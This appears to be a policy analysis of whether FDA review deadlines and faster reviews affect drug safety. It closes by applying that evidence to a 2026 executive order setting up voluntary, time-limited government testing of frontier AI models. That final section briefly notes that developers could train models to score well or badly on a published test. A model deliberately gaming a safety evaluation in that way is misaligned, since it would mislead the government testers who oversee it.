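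The study of judges is the only one of the four natural experiments that varies the time allowed for a decision. Decisions by judges who had thirteen months held up slightly better on appeal than the same kind of decisions made under the shorter deadline. The average motion took only 5.4 months, so even the shorter deadline allowed more time than most motions needed. A deadline too short for the average case might do more damage.

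### Hours of work and the easier answer

Patent examiners' grant rates show what happens when an official does less work on a case, which either a deadline or a heavy caseload can cause. They don't show whether decisions get worse as a date approaches, because the examiners have less time for each application, not a nearer deadline. A drug reviewer with ten months and many applications may have fewer hours for each than a reviewer with six months and two applications. A longer review period would help the first reviewer only if the extra weeks went to the application in question.

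Whether deadline pressure causes more wrongful approvals or more wrongful refusals depends on which answer is easier to give. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, and a procurement officer who buys nothing loses the unspent budget, so pressure pushes both towards saying yes. A judge has to rule one way or the other, and pressure did not noticeably change how often judges granted motions.

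The FDA differs from all of these because a firm must show that its drug is safe and effective, and a review team short of time can decline approval by sending a complete response letter. The patent results are therefore a poor guide to how many more drugs a rushed FDA would approve.

The court and patent studies make it more plausible that pressure causes some of the excess among near-deadline drugs. Judges and examiners could not easily arrange for difficult cases to come under the most pressure, yet the quality of their decisions still fell under pressure. However, the effect on judges was small, and neither study shows how large the effect on drug reviewers would be. The December study is about drugs, but it does less to answer the sorting objection because reviewers chose which drugs to approve in December.

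## Studies of review speed and of the user-fee law as a whole

Several researchers have asked whether faster review, or the user-fee law as a whole, made new drugs less safe. These questions differ from whether approvals just before a goal date are worse, because the law affected safety in several ways at once. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang (2008) describe risk as rising when reviews get shorter, but falling when the FDA has more staff, because reviewers can then catch more in the same time. Clinical trials also grew larger after 1992, which lowered risk further. But more drugs reached the American market first, so the FDA could learn less from patients abroad. A study that finds no change in safety after 1992 may therefore be measuring effects that cancel out.

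### Review time and reports of serious reactions

Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, has produced the main evidence that faster reviews do harm. Her 2002 study covered drugs approved from 1990 to 1995 and, according to Grabowski and Wang, linked shorter reviews to more reports of drug reactions that killed or hospitalized patients. In *The risk we bear* (2008), she extended the period to 2001 and found the same link.

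The federal agency AHRQ helped fund the 2008 study and summarized it in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The 310 drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years, including 17,797 deaths. The average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 to less than 17 months for those approved from 1996 on. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions, or about 37 more reports over two years for the average drug, including six deaths.

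Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002 and counted serious reactions in each drug's launch year and the next two years. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, and concluded that faster reviews had not made drugs riskier.

Grabowski and Wang's estimates are nevertheless compatible with Olson's. The table shows the change in reports that each study implies for a ten-month cut in review time. The figures for Grabowski and Wang, shown with 95% confidence intervals, are calculated from their published coefficients and standard errors and assume a cut from 24 months to 14.

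| Analysis | Serious reactions | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson (2008) | 12% more | 11% more | 11% more |
| Grabowski and Wang, logarithm of review time | 4% more (5% fewer to 15% more) | 6% more (4% fewer to 16% more) | 7% more (7% fewer to 22% more) |
| Grabowski and Wang, months of review | 6% more (2% fewer to 15% more) | 6% more (2% fewer to 15% more) | 11% more (0% to 22% more) |
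| Grabowski and Wang, logarithm, only drugs submitted under the law | 1% fewer (14% fewer to 14% more) | No change (12% fewer to 14% more) | No change (17% fewer to 22% more) |

All of Olson's estimates fall inside Grabowski and Wang's intervals, so Grabowski and Wang's results are consistent with both a 12% increase and no increase. When they treat every month of review alike, their estimate for deaths matches Olson's and is statistically significant. They suspect that a few unusual drugs produced this result, because it disappears when they use the logarithm of review time, which gives very long reviews less weight.

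A single drug can distort such an analysis. The abortion pill Mifeprex took 54 months to be approved amid political controversy, and it had by far the highest number of serious reports per unit sold, partly because each patient takes only one pill.

Grabowski and Wang say their results differ from those of Olson's 2002 study mainly because she left out how long a drug had been on sale abroad and whether it carried a boxed warning from the start. This cannot explain her 2008 result, because she adjusted for both variables and still found a link. The measure of drug use may matter more, since Olson took hers from a household survey, whereas Grabowski and Wang had sales data that included hospitals. If the FDA reviews many hospital drugs quickly, a household survey would understate their use and make them look more dangerous than they are.

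Adjusting for launches abroad also has a drawback. Grabowski and Wang's model implies that a drug already on sale abroad for a year had about 28% fewer serious reports than one launched first in the United States. If faster review is one reason firms now launch in the United States first, the adjustment leaves some of the harm caused by speed out of the estimate. Without the adjustment, however, harm resulting from firms' commercial decisions about where to launch would be attributed to the FDA.

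The last row of the table, which covers drugs submitted under the user-fee law, is the most relevant to current deadlines. The estimated effect of speed there is close to zero. The link in the longer samples may come mainly from comparing reviews of two or three years with reviews of about one, which reveals little about the difference between ten months and twelve. However, the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect in this range.

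### Withdrawals and boxed warnings before and after the law

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found no statistically significant difference between the shares of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. Ernst Berndt described the work at a public meeting, transcribed in FDA's *Panel 2* (2005). The team studied all 662 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1979 and 2004. To account for the drugs' different ages, they drew survival curves, which show the share of drugs still on the market after each year.

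The two curves converged after about 12 years on the market, but this part of the comparison includes few drugs, because only those approved at the start of the user-fee programme had been on sale that long. Withdrawn drugs also spent less than half as long on the market as they did before the law. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a drug approved in 2000 had not yet been on sale for ten years at the time of the study and so could not have been withdrawn that late.

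At the same FDA meeting, Kenneth Kaitin of Tufts University reported 8 safety withdrawals among drugs approved from 1981 to 1992 (2.8%) and 11 among those approved from 1993 to 2004 (3.1%). He concluded that approval time had no relationship "whatsoever" with withdrawal, but the numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The odds ratio is 1.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.8, so the odds of withdrawal could have more than doubled after the law or fallen by half. Berndt warned that the rates also change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether to count a drug that returns to the market under restrictions.

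Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, did find a difference when they counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals. Within 16 years of approval, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The Hospitalist reports that the sample was 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, and that half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years. A study that followed drugs for only a few years would miss most of these warnings.

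Frank and colleagues say they could not establish what caused the increase. PNHP, a physicians' advocacy group, points to shorter reviews and to the FDA's greater power to require studies after approval, which may have left more safety questions unanswered at approval.

The increase could also mean that the FDA became more willing to issue warnings. The class-wide warnings on psychiatric drugs in 2005 and 2006 would have reached a drug in those classes approved in 1996 about ten years after its approval, and the study would have counted them. They would have reached one approved in 1980 after about 25 years, too late for the 16-year comparison. Following all drugs for the same number of years therefore doesn't remove the effect of changes in FDA practice.

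The findings on withdrawals and boxed warnings are compatible, because samples of this size could easily miss a real increase in withdrawals.

### How an average can hide a deadline effect

In the FDA's 2008 data, 88 of 314 drugs, or 28%, were near-deadline approvals. If deadline pressure doubled the risk of withdrawal for these drugs, from 2.7% to 5.4%, and did not affect the rest, the average risk would rise only to about 3.5%. A before-and-after study would need about 8,000 drugs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

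The extra reviewers could also offset the increase completely. If they cut the risk of every drug by 22% while deadline pressure doubled the risk of 28% of drugs, the average risk would be the same as before the law. A study of the whole law would correctly find no loss of safety, even though deadline pressure would cause more than a fifth of the remaining problems.

Studies of speed can also miss a deadline effect if they fit a straight line to review time. Suppose equal numbers of drugs are approved in months 5, 10 and 15, with a deadline in month 10, and 4%, 8% and 4% of them later have safety problems. The fitted line is flat, so review time appears not to matter, even though the drugs approved in month 10 are twice as likely to have problems as the others. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found what one would expect from such a pattern, with more problems among drugs approved near the deadline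 but no ability to predict problems from review length.

For the same reasons, Olson's results are not evidence that goal dates cause rushed decisions. Shorter reviews could be riskier even if the FDA had no deadlines.

### Thinner evidence and shorter review

Some of the harm that critics attribute to fast review may come from weaker evidence. Priority review gives the FDA less time without reducing what a firm has to prove, but accelerated approval lets a firm show an effect on an indirect measure, such as tumour growth, rather than on survival. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the expedited routes often allow approval on fewer and shorter trials. More review time would not reveal a side effect that appears only after the trials end.

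Grabowski and Wang's regression helps to separate the effects of fast review and weak evidence. Among drugs with the same review time and other recorded traits, accelerated approvals had about 1.8 times as many serious reports as other drugs. The ratio falls to 1.5 and is no longer statistically significant when the sample contains only drugs submitted under the user-fee law. Downing and colleagues also found more safety events among accelerated approvals (BenefitsPRO, 2017), but fewer among drugs with short reviews. Both results suggest that weak evidence is a bigger problem than fast review. However, accelerated approvals often treat cancer or AIDS, and patients with these diseases are more likely to die or enter hospital whatever drug they take.

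Doernberg and colleagues used more recent data, on 560 approvals, to test the effect of the FDA Amendments Act, a 2007 drug-safety law that gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. Within five years of approval, the agency took safety action on 20.7% of the 164 drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of the 396 approved after it (rate ratio 0.69, interval 0.47 to 1.02). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the drugs, however, the first action seemed to come sooner for drugs approved after the law (time ratio 0.40, interval 0.15 to 1.07). Neither result is statistically significant.

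Among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The researchers think the FDA's new power to impose label changes could explain this, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Earlier warnings may therefore reflect better monitoring rather than less safe drugs, which is also a reason to be cautious about the increase Frank and colleagues found.

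Doernberg and colleagues examined two designations that speed up the development of drugs for serious conditions, using data on the 260 most recent drugs. Drugs with "fast track" status had their first safety action in about a fifth of the time other drugs took, and those with "breakthrough" status in about a tenth. Short reviews are unlikely to be the main cause, since drugs with reviews of more than 400 days also had earlier actions.

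*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), but most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, a type of change that Doernberg and colleagues did not count. Withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications affected at most 12 drugs (23%). Doernberg and colleagues also found a share of 23% in their much broader sample, though the two studies followed drugs for different lengths of time.

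Safety actions were more common among the cancer drugs that went on to win full approval (26 of 33) than among those that did not (10 of 19). The difference could be due to chance, or drugs that prove useful may get larger trials and more patients, which reveal more of their side effects.

Citeline's *Not So Fast On Expedited Approvals, Drug Safety Researchers Caution* describes an analysis which concluded that postponing tests until after approval gets drugs to patients sooner but weakens the evaluation of safety. The user-fee programme did not at first make up for this with better monitoring. A National Academies report found that the FDA's drug centre had used its additional staff largely to shorten review times.

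### Weighing earlier access against harm

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the user-fee law gave patients and firms a combined benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They compared this gain with an upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew.

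The upper bound attributes all the harm from these drugs to the law, which is generous to the law's critics because the FDA might have approved some of them anyway. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, and it relies on adverse-event reports, which miss most cases.

The estimate based on the reports was 1,349 deaths for the painkiller Vioxx. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared heart attacks among Californian patients who took different painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, of which 44% were fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. At the 16.2 years lost per death that Philipson and colleagues assume, about 627,000 life-years were lost to Vioxx alone, 11 times their upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs. An FDA official objected that Graham's death estimate came from a model with many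 assumptions.

Whether the estimated harm from Vioxx outweighs the law's gains depends on what would have happened without the law. If a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, the losses exceed the gains. If the law only brought the drug to market six months sooner, it was responsible for roughly a tenth of the five years of sales, and so for about 63,000 lost life-years, well below the lowest estimate of the gains. No study has established which is closer to the truth.

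The law mainly sped up approvals rather than increasing their number. Berndt estimates that the FDA had approved 220 new drugs under the law by 1997, compared with 187 without it, but that by 2002 the gap had narrowed to 389 against 376. Faster review may also encourage firms to develop more drugs. *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (Chorniy, Blair and Bailey, 2020) associates a three-month delay with one fewer drug in development for the same disease. The paper is a policy brief that argues for faster approval, and the association does not show that the delay caused the difference.

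The FDA could spend a little more time on drugs approved near their deadlines and still keep most of the large gains from faster review, so those gains do not justify rushing the last weeks of a review. Berndt estimated that average review time would have fallen to about 20 months without the user-fee law, but it fell to less than 15. If the FDA spent one more month on each of the 28% of drugs approved near their deadlines, the average would rise by 0.28 months, about a twentieth of the time saved.

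If the gains are proportional to the time saved, the extra month would mean the loss of 7,000 to 16,000 life-years over the period that Philipson and colleagues studied. It would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than that. This assumes that reviewers would use the month to study the drug rather than just rush a month later.

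## Reviewers' accounts and the FDA's changes to its own clock

FDA reviewers have described what the end of the review period is like, and their accounts help in judging whether they would spend an extra month studying the drug. The fullest source is *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The director of the FDA's drug centre had asked for the inquiry.

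### The 2003 survey

The inspectors invited all of the centre's reviewers to complete an anonymous online questionnaire. Of an estimated 846 eligible people, 401 answered (47%). Two-thirds of the respondents were primary reviewers, who evaluate the data first-hand. The rest included senior reviewers and project managers.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that six months was too short for a priority review, and 25% said that ten months was too short for a standard one. Among those with at least five years at the agency, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews, mainly because reviewers lacked time. Eighteen percent of all respondents said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approving it, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality.

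More than half of the reviewers did not answer the survey, and the inspectors could not check how they differed from those who did. Among respondents, 58% found six months too short. The share among all reviewers could be anywhere from 27%, if every non-respondent thought six months was enough, to 80%, if none did. Overworked reviewers may have had no time for the survey, while unhappy ones may have been keener to fill it in. About one reviewer in twelve had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations, even assuming that no non-respondent had.

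The questions about six and ten months concern the time allowed for review, so the answers don't show whether reviews get worse as the goal date approaches. The question about pressure didn't cover its source, so the pressure could have come from a manager, the firm or the deadline. The reviewers' complaints don't match the later safety record very well. They were most worried about six-month reviews, but Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among drugs reviewed in under 200 days.

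The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that most reviewers were still confident in the FDA's decisions, 64% on safety and 70% on labelling. PEER, a campaign group that published more detailed results from the same survey, stresses that only 12% were "completely confident" that labelling decisions dealt adequately with key safety concerns. Both are accurate, because most of the 70% chose an answer short of complete confidence.

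In interviews, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring key data to meet the goals. The inspectors had no evidence of a threat to public health, but they had not looked for any. Reviewers are better placed than anyone else to report which tasks they have to rush, but they can't reliably report the resulting mistakes, since a reviewer who missed a danger would usually not know it.

The survey also suggests that some doubts never reach the written record. About a fifth of respondents (21%) said the agency left little or no room for differing scientific opinions, and only 17% told the inspectors that it had adequate procedures for disagreements "to a great extent", according to PEER. The inspectors thought reviewers might keep quiet for fear of slowing the process. They found one documented disagreement in the files of the 15 new molecular entities the FDA approved in fiscal 2001.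 Such files would be of little use to researchers who want to adjust for how doubtful a review team was.

### Labels in the last two weeks

The inspectors' best evidence about the end of the review comes from those 15 files, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Firms submitted 27% of their labelling amendments in the last 14 days of the review. If amendments arrived evenly over ten months, about 5% would arrive then. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a team can't settle the label before it has assessed the data, but the inspectors considered the label negotiations too compressed, with some continuing until the day of approval.

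This fits the idea that a hurried team may settle for a weaker warning, but the FDA may instead have used the last two weeks to insist on a stronger one. The HHS Office of Inspector General also notes that firms worried about lawsuits may want to list every possible side effect, while the FDA wants a label that doctors can use.

The FDA sometimes delays a drug's approval because of its label. In the agency's analysis of 26 new molecular entities approved in 2000 and 2001, two needed another review cycle primarily because of labelling. So a review team can refuse to concede on labelling at the deadline, though two cases don't show how often teams conceded.

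Firms told the inspectors that reviewers started too late, which created bottlenecks at the end. If the firms were right, a longer deadline might just let reviewers start later. Drafting the label earlier would help more than extra time.

### Advisory committees

A review team can also ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss a drug, usually in public. Reviewers estimated that planning and holding a meeting takes about two months, and managers said the goals could discourage them from calling one. Meetings on new drug applications fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, partly because firms submitted fewer applications.

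The table gives the HHS Office of Inspector General's estimates of the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee.

| Year of approval | All new drugs | New molecular entities | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 19% | 40% | 60% | 3% |
| 1999 | 24% | 37% | 50% | 11% |
| 2000 | 11% | 19% | 30% | 6% |
| 2001 | 12% | 21% | 30% | 9% |

The overall fall is probably more than chance, but the shorter review clock does not explain it. The share fell among priority drugs, whose goal stayed at six months. Among standard drugs, whose goal was moving from 12 months to ten, the share was low in every year and higher in 2001 than in 1998. A growing workload is a more likely cause, since it could make the six-month goal harder to meet.

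Carpenter and colleagues studied a longer period, covering drugs approved between 1986 and 2006. Drugs reviewed under the user-fee deadlines were significantly less likely to go to a committee before approval than those reviewed without them. They suggest this is one way deadlines might cause harm, because committees also help with labels. In a sample of 26 committee meetings on new molecular entities in 2008, every meeting discussed the label, and only two did so cursorily.

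The result for near-deadline approvals is much less certain. These drugs went to committees less often than others, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. It could also arise without any rushing, because a committee meeting can delay a drug's approval past the goal date and so put the drug in the comparison group.

A lower rate of committee review might also mean that near-deadline drugs were easier to judge. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used committee review in roughly this way in 2008. According to Psychiatric Times' *Last Minute Drug Approvals Linked to Postmarket Safety Issues*, they did not consider near-deadline drugs inherently riskier, partly because those drugs were no more likely to have needed a committee. It is hard to use the same variable as a sign of both how risky a drug is and how carefully the FDA reviewed it.

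### Extending the clock

The FDA already gets more time when a firm submits a major amendment late in the review. A team with doubts can therefore ask the firm for a large new analysis, and the reply may extend the clock. The stopping models leave out this option. The extension depends on new material from the firm, so a team that only needs another month to think about the existing data doesn't qualify.

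Extensions often did not lead to approval in the first cycle. Of the 15 new molecular entities whose files the inspectors read, 11 had a major amendment, and the FDA approved none of those 11 in one cycle. Most of that year's new molecular entities therefore reached approval with a later goal date. A study that counts only from the first submission would miss those later dates.

The HHS Office of Inspector General suggested that the FDA consider allowing one or two more months for reviews that used an advisory committee, and perhaps adding one or two months to the ten-month goal for standard drugs. The FDA broadly agreed with the office's recommendations. However, the 2002 renewal of the user-fee law had recently kept all the existing goals and instead relied on funding almost 300 additional employees over five years.

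Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn also argued that the FDA could have been just as efficient, with less risk, if it had relied more on hiring and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. Their claim about risk depends on their disputed finding, and their claim about efficiency is untested because the same law introduced both the staff and the deadlines.

According to a footnote by Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA began to relax its adherence to the goals in March and April 2008. Their safety analysis covers approvals only through 2007, so it can't show whether the relaxation helped. If pressure to meet the date causes harm, the excess of safety problems among near-deadline drugs should have shrunk from 2008. But the FDA gained new powers over labels at about the same time, which would make it hard to attribute any change to the looser dates. The relaxation also seems not to have lasted,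 since GAO found the agency meeting its goals for applications from fiscal 2014 onwards.

Another approach is to find problems earlier, so that fewer remain for the last weeks. An independent evaluation published by the FDA covered all 77 applications for new molecular entities that firms submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2004 and that had a first decision by December 2004. The evaluators named firms' slow or missing replies to reviewers' concerns as one possible reason why drugs needed several review cycles. They studied how the FDA managed its reviews and did not set out to judge the reviews' scientific quality, so a higher rate of first-cycle approval would count as a success whether or not the drugs were safe.

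The 2012 programme for new molecular entities combined both approaches. It starts the review clock after a 60-day filing period, in which the FDA decides whether an application is complete enough to review. A standard review now takes up to 12 months from submission, and a priority review up to eight. The programme also added a mid-cycle communication and a late-cycle meeting, at which the FDA can tell the firm about unresolved problems in time to deal with them.

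The two extra months give reviewers more time but leave a fixed deadline. Approvals still bunch at that deadline, as the 2019 approvals that HHS examined show. The meetings are the more promising remedy for a last-minute rush because they move some of the argument earlier. The extra months help only if reviewers don't use them for other applications.

### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA moved in the opposite direction by launching the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. Newsmax's *FDA to Use Vouchers to Shorten Drug Review Time* (2025) reports that the agency promised to keep its rigorous standards for safety, efficacy and quality.

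The FDA planned to save time by having experts from several offices meet for an intensive one-day session instead of passing the file between them, according to TechTarget's *FDA voucher program expedites high-need drug approvals*. Firms had to send the manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the final application, which would give reviewers three to four months with those parts. Having the draft label early could ease the rush that the inspectors described in 2003. The FDA could still extend a review if the trial results were ambiguous or the application was incomplete or unusually complex.

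The FDA approved the first four drugs within two months, as BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported in March 2026. These were not typical new drugs; one was a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, and another was a form of the antibiotic Augmentin that the agency had first approved in 2002. Reviewers could presumably check these much faster than a new molecular entity, so the four approvals are weak evidence of how a two-month review would work for an unfamiliar drug.

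By June 2026 the FDA had issued 22 vouchers and approved seven of the drugs, including a gene therapy for hearing loss, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. By November it had approved 12. Wingrove and Abutaleb report in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat* that the programme had brought several of these approvals forward by eight months or more.

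The agency rejected a drug for the blood disorder porphyria. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that it also delayed two other reviews, partly because of safety concerns that included the death of a patient taking one of the drugs. These delays support Woodcock's argument that the FDA will miss a date or refuse a drug if it has serious doubts. But they involved dangers that were already plain, and a very short review is more likely to miss a danger that takes weeks of analysis to notice.

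In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, seven current or recently departed employees described alarm and confusion among staff, and some reviewers of an obesity pill had heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, said that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one to two months and lacked the resources to try. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. A spokesman for HHS replied that the programme put "gold standard scientific review" first.

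Other objections had little to do with speed. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews, and several vouchers went to firms that had agreed to cut their prices. Two senior officials declined to sign the approvals amid doubts about who had the legal authority to sign them, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. Richard Pazdur, a former senior FDA drug regulator, said the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). In June 2026 an internal memo confirmed that a former acting head of the drug centre had interfered in the review of the diabetes drug Tzield. The drug's maker had reportedly asked to give up its voucher.

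The programme's future is unclear. Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it, resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme and that new applications were not progressing. An FDA spokesperson said the work was continuing and career staff were still evaluating drugs with vouchers. The nine products still in the programme may return to the standard timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

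It is much too early to judge the safety of the 12 approved drugs, and even with time, 12 drugs are too few to provide much evidence. At the rate Doernberg and colleagues found for recent drugs, one or two of the 12 would have a safety action within five years. If one-month reviews doubled that risk, the expected number would be three or four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The vouchers also combine effects that a study would need to separate. When the review window is two months or less, every approval that meets the target is both fast and, by the usual definition, near-deadline. These approvals also came through an unusual chain of command, and the commissioner's office had picked the drugs. If these drugs later have more safety problems than others, it will be very hard to tell which of these features was responsible.

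### Fewer reviewers with the same goal dates

The FDA began the voucher programme while it was losing staff. The drug centre lost nearly 20% of its workforce to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations, and it had five directors in about a year, according to The Independent. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a lawyer who advises firms on FDA matters as saying that the shortages are unlikely to end soon.

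If the staff losses fell evenly on reviewers and the number of applications stayed the same, work that used to take ten months would take twelve and a half. New recruits will not make up for the losses at once, because experienced reviewers have to train them. In the 2003 inquiry, reviewers complained that they had too little time, even though user fees had paid for about 700 additional employees over the previous decade.

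With its review deadlines unchanged, the FDA can absorb the staff cuts by missing goal dates, issuing more complete response letters, or spending less time on each drug. Only the last is hard for firms and investors to see. The FDA also has a strong reason to meet its goal dates, because the user-fee law is due for renewal in 2027 and Congress has tied renewals to the agency's performance. A good record on goal dates in this period would therefore be weak evidence that the staff cuts had done no harm.

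## The record so far of time-limited reviews of frontier AI models

President Donald Trump created a time-limited government review for some AI models when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Developers take part voluntarily, and the government cannot approve or reject a model at the end, so the review lacks the kind of decision that the drug studies examined.

### The terms of the June 2026 order

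*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber defence agency, CISA).

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it.

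Their second task was to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The review window covers up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those trusted partners, not 30 days before public release, as news reports often describe it. If partners get a model three weeks before the public does, the government could have it for 51 days before public release. The order sets no limit on testing in those last three weeks.

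"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could give the government access only three days before sending the model to partners and still be within the terms. The developer also decides when to grant access and when it plans to release the model, which gives it much more control over the timing of the review than a drug firm has over the timing of an FDA review.

The order has no provision for testing that is unfinished when the window closes. It doesn't mention extensions or require the government to report its findings to anyone at the end. It states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so the government gains no power to block a release. The order also creates no right that a court could enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it to sue an agency that kept testing past day 30, whereas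 a drug firm could sue the FDA over the 180-day limit, as Sandoz did.

The order covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order.

The early-access window is meant for defense as well as testing. The order tells CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and trusted partners are meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Some of the benefit of early access would come from letting defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same model, a benefit with no real equivalent in drug review.

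### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the signing that day. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft in which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release.

The companies' reported counter-proposal comes from CNN. Gold and Holmes's *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I* cites two unnamed sources who said that some of the AI companies involved preferred a shorter period, "such as 14 days". It does not identify the companies. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, also reports that some industry officials were pushing for 14 days, but it may rely on the same reporting. The figure is best treated as a private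 suggestion from some companies rather than an agreed industry position.

Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump had worried the May version of the order would stifle American companies in their race with China. A June CNN report carried by the television station KRDO cites industry sources who said many companies wanted a shorter review because AI models develop so rapidly. A meeting of senior advisers and cabinet officials the day before the signing helped push the new version through.

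Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds the more practical concern that developers might be unable to share a model with allied countries for their own safety tests while the US government had it, for up to 90 days.

None of these reasons for shortening the window concerns how long it takes to test a model. Thirty days looks like a political compromise, much closer to the companies' reported 14 days than to the draft's 90.

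The window may have been cut by less than it seems if the two versions counted back from different dates. The leaked draft reportedly counted from "wider release", while the signed order counts from release to trusted partners. However, the only notable differences BGR names in this part of the order are the shorter window and the addition of the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the departments must consult, which suggests that both versions count back from the same point.

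### The government's testers

The government was already testing models before the order. According to the consulting firm EY, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements on 5 May with several leading developers for access to their models before release. Later that month, Gold and Holmes found that the announcement was no longer on the department's website.

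According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI hired and fired a director within days in April, lost his replacement after a few months, and has had no permanent head since. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could politicize the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

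The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its entire budget for 30 days is about $820,000, which would have to be split if two developers asked for a review in the same month. The order makes the NSA, rather than the centre, the lead agency. The NSA has far greater resources, but the number of its staff who test AI models is not public.

Unlike the user-fee law, Order 14409 provides no money for extra staff, and it applies only as far as existing funds allow. An evaluation team that can't add staff could run short of time even if 30 days would be plenty for a larger team.

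### An unpublished framework

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was complete, so the agencies seem to have finished very close to their own deadline. On 29 July, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions.

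Those questions remain open for anyone outside the process. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 August. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. It had still not appeared on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

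The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and the questions might help attackers. These reasons do not justify keeping the procedure secret. The FDA publishes its goals and its record of meeting them without revealing any firm's trade secrets.

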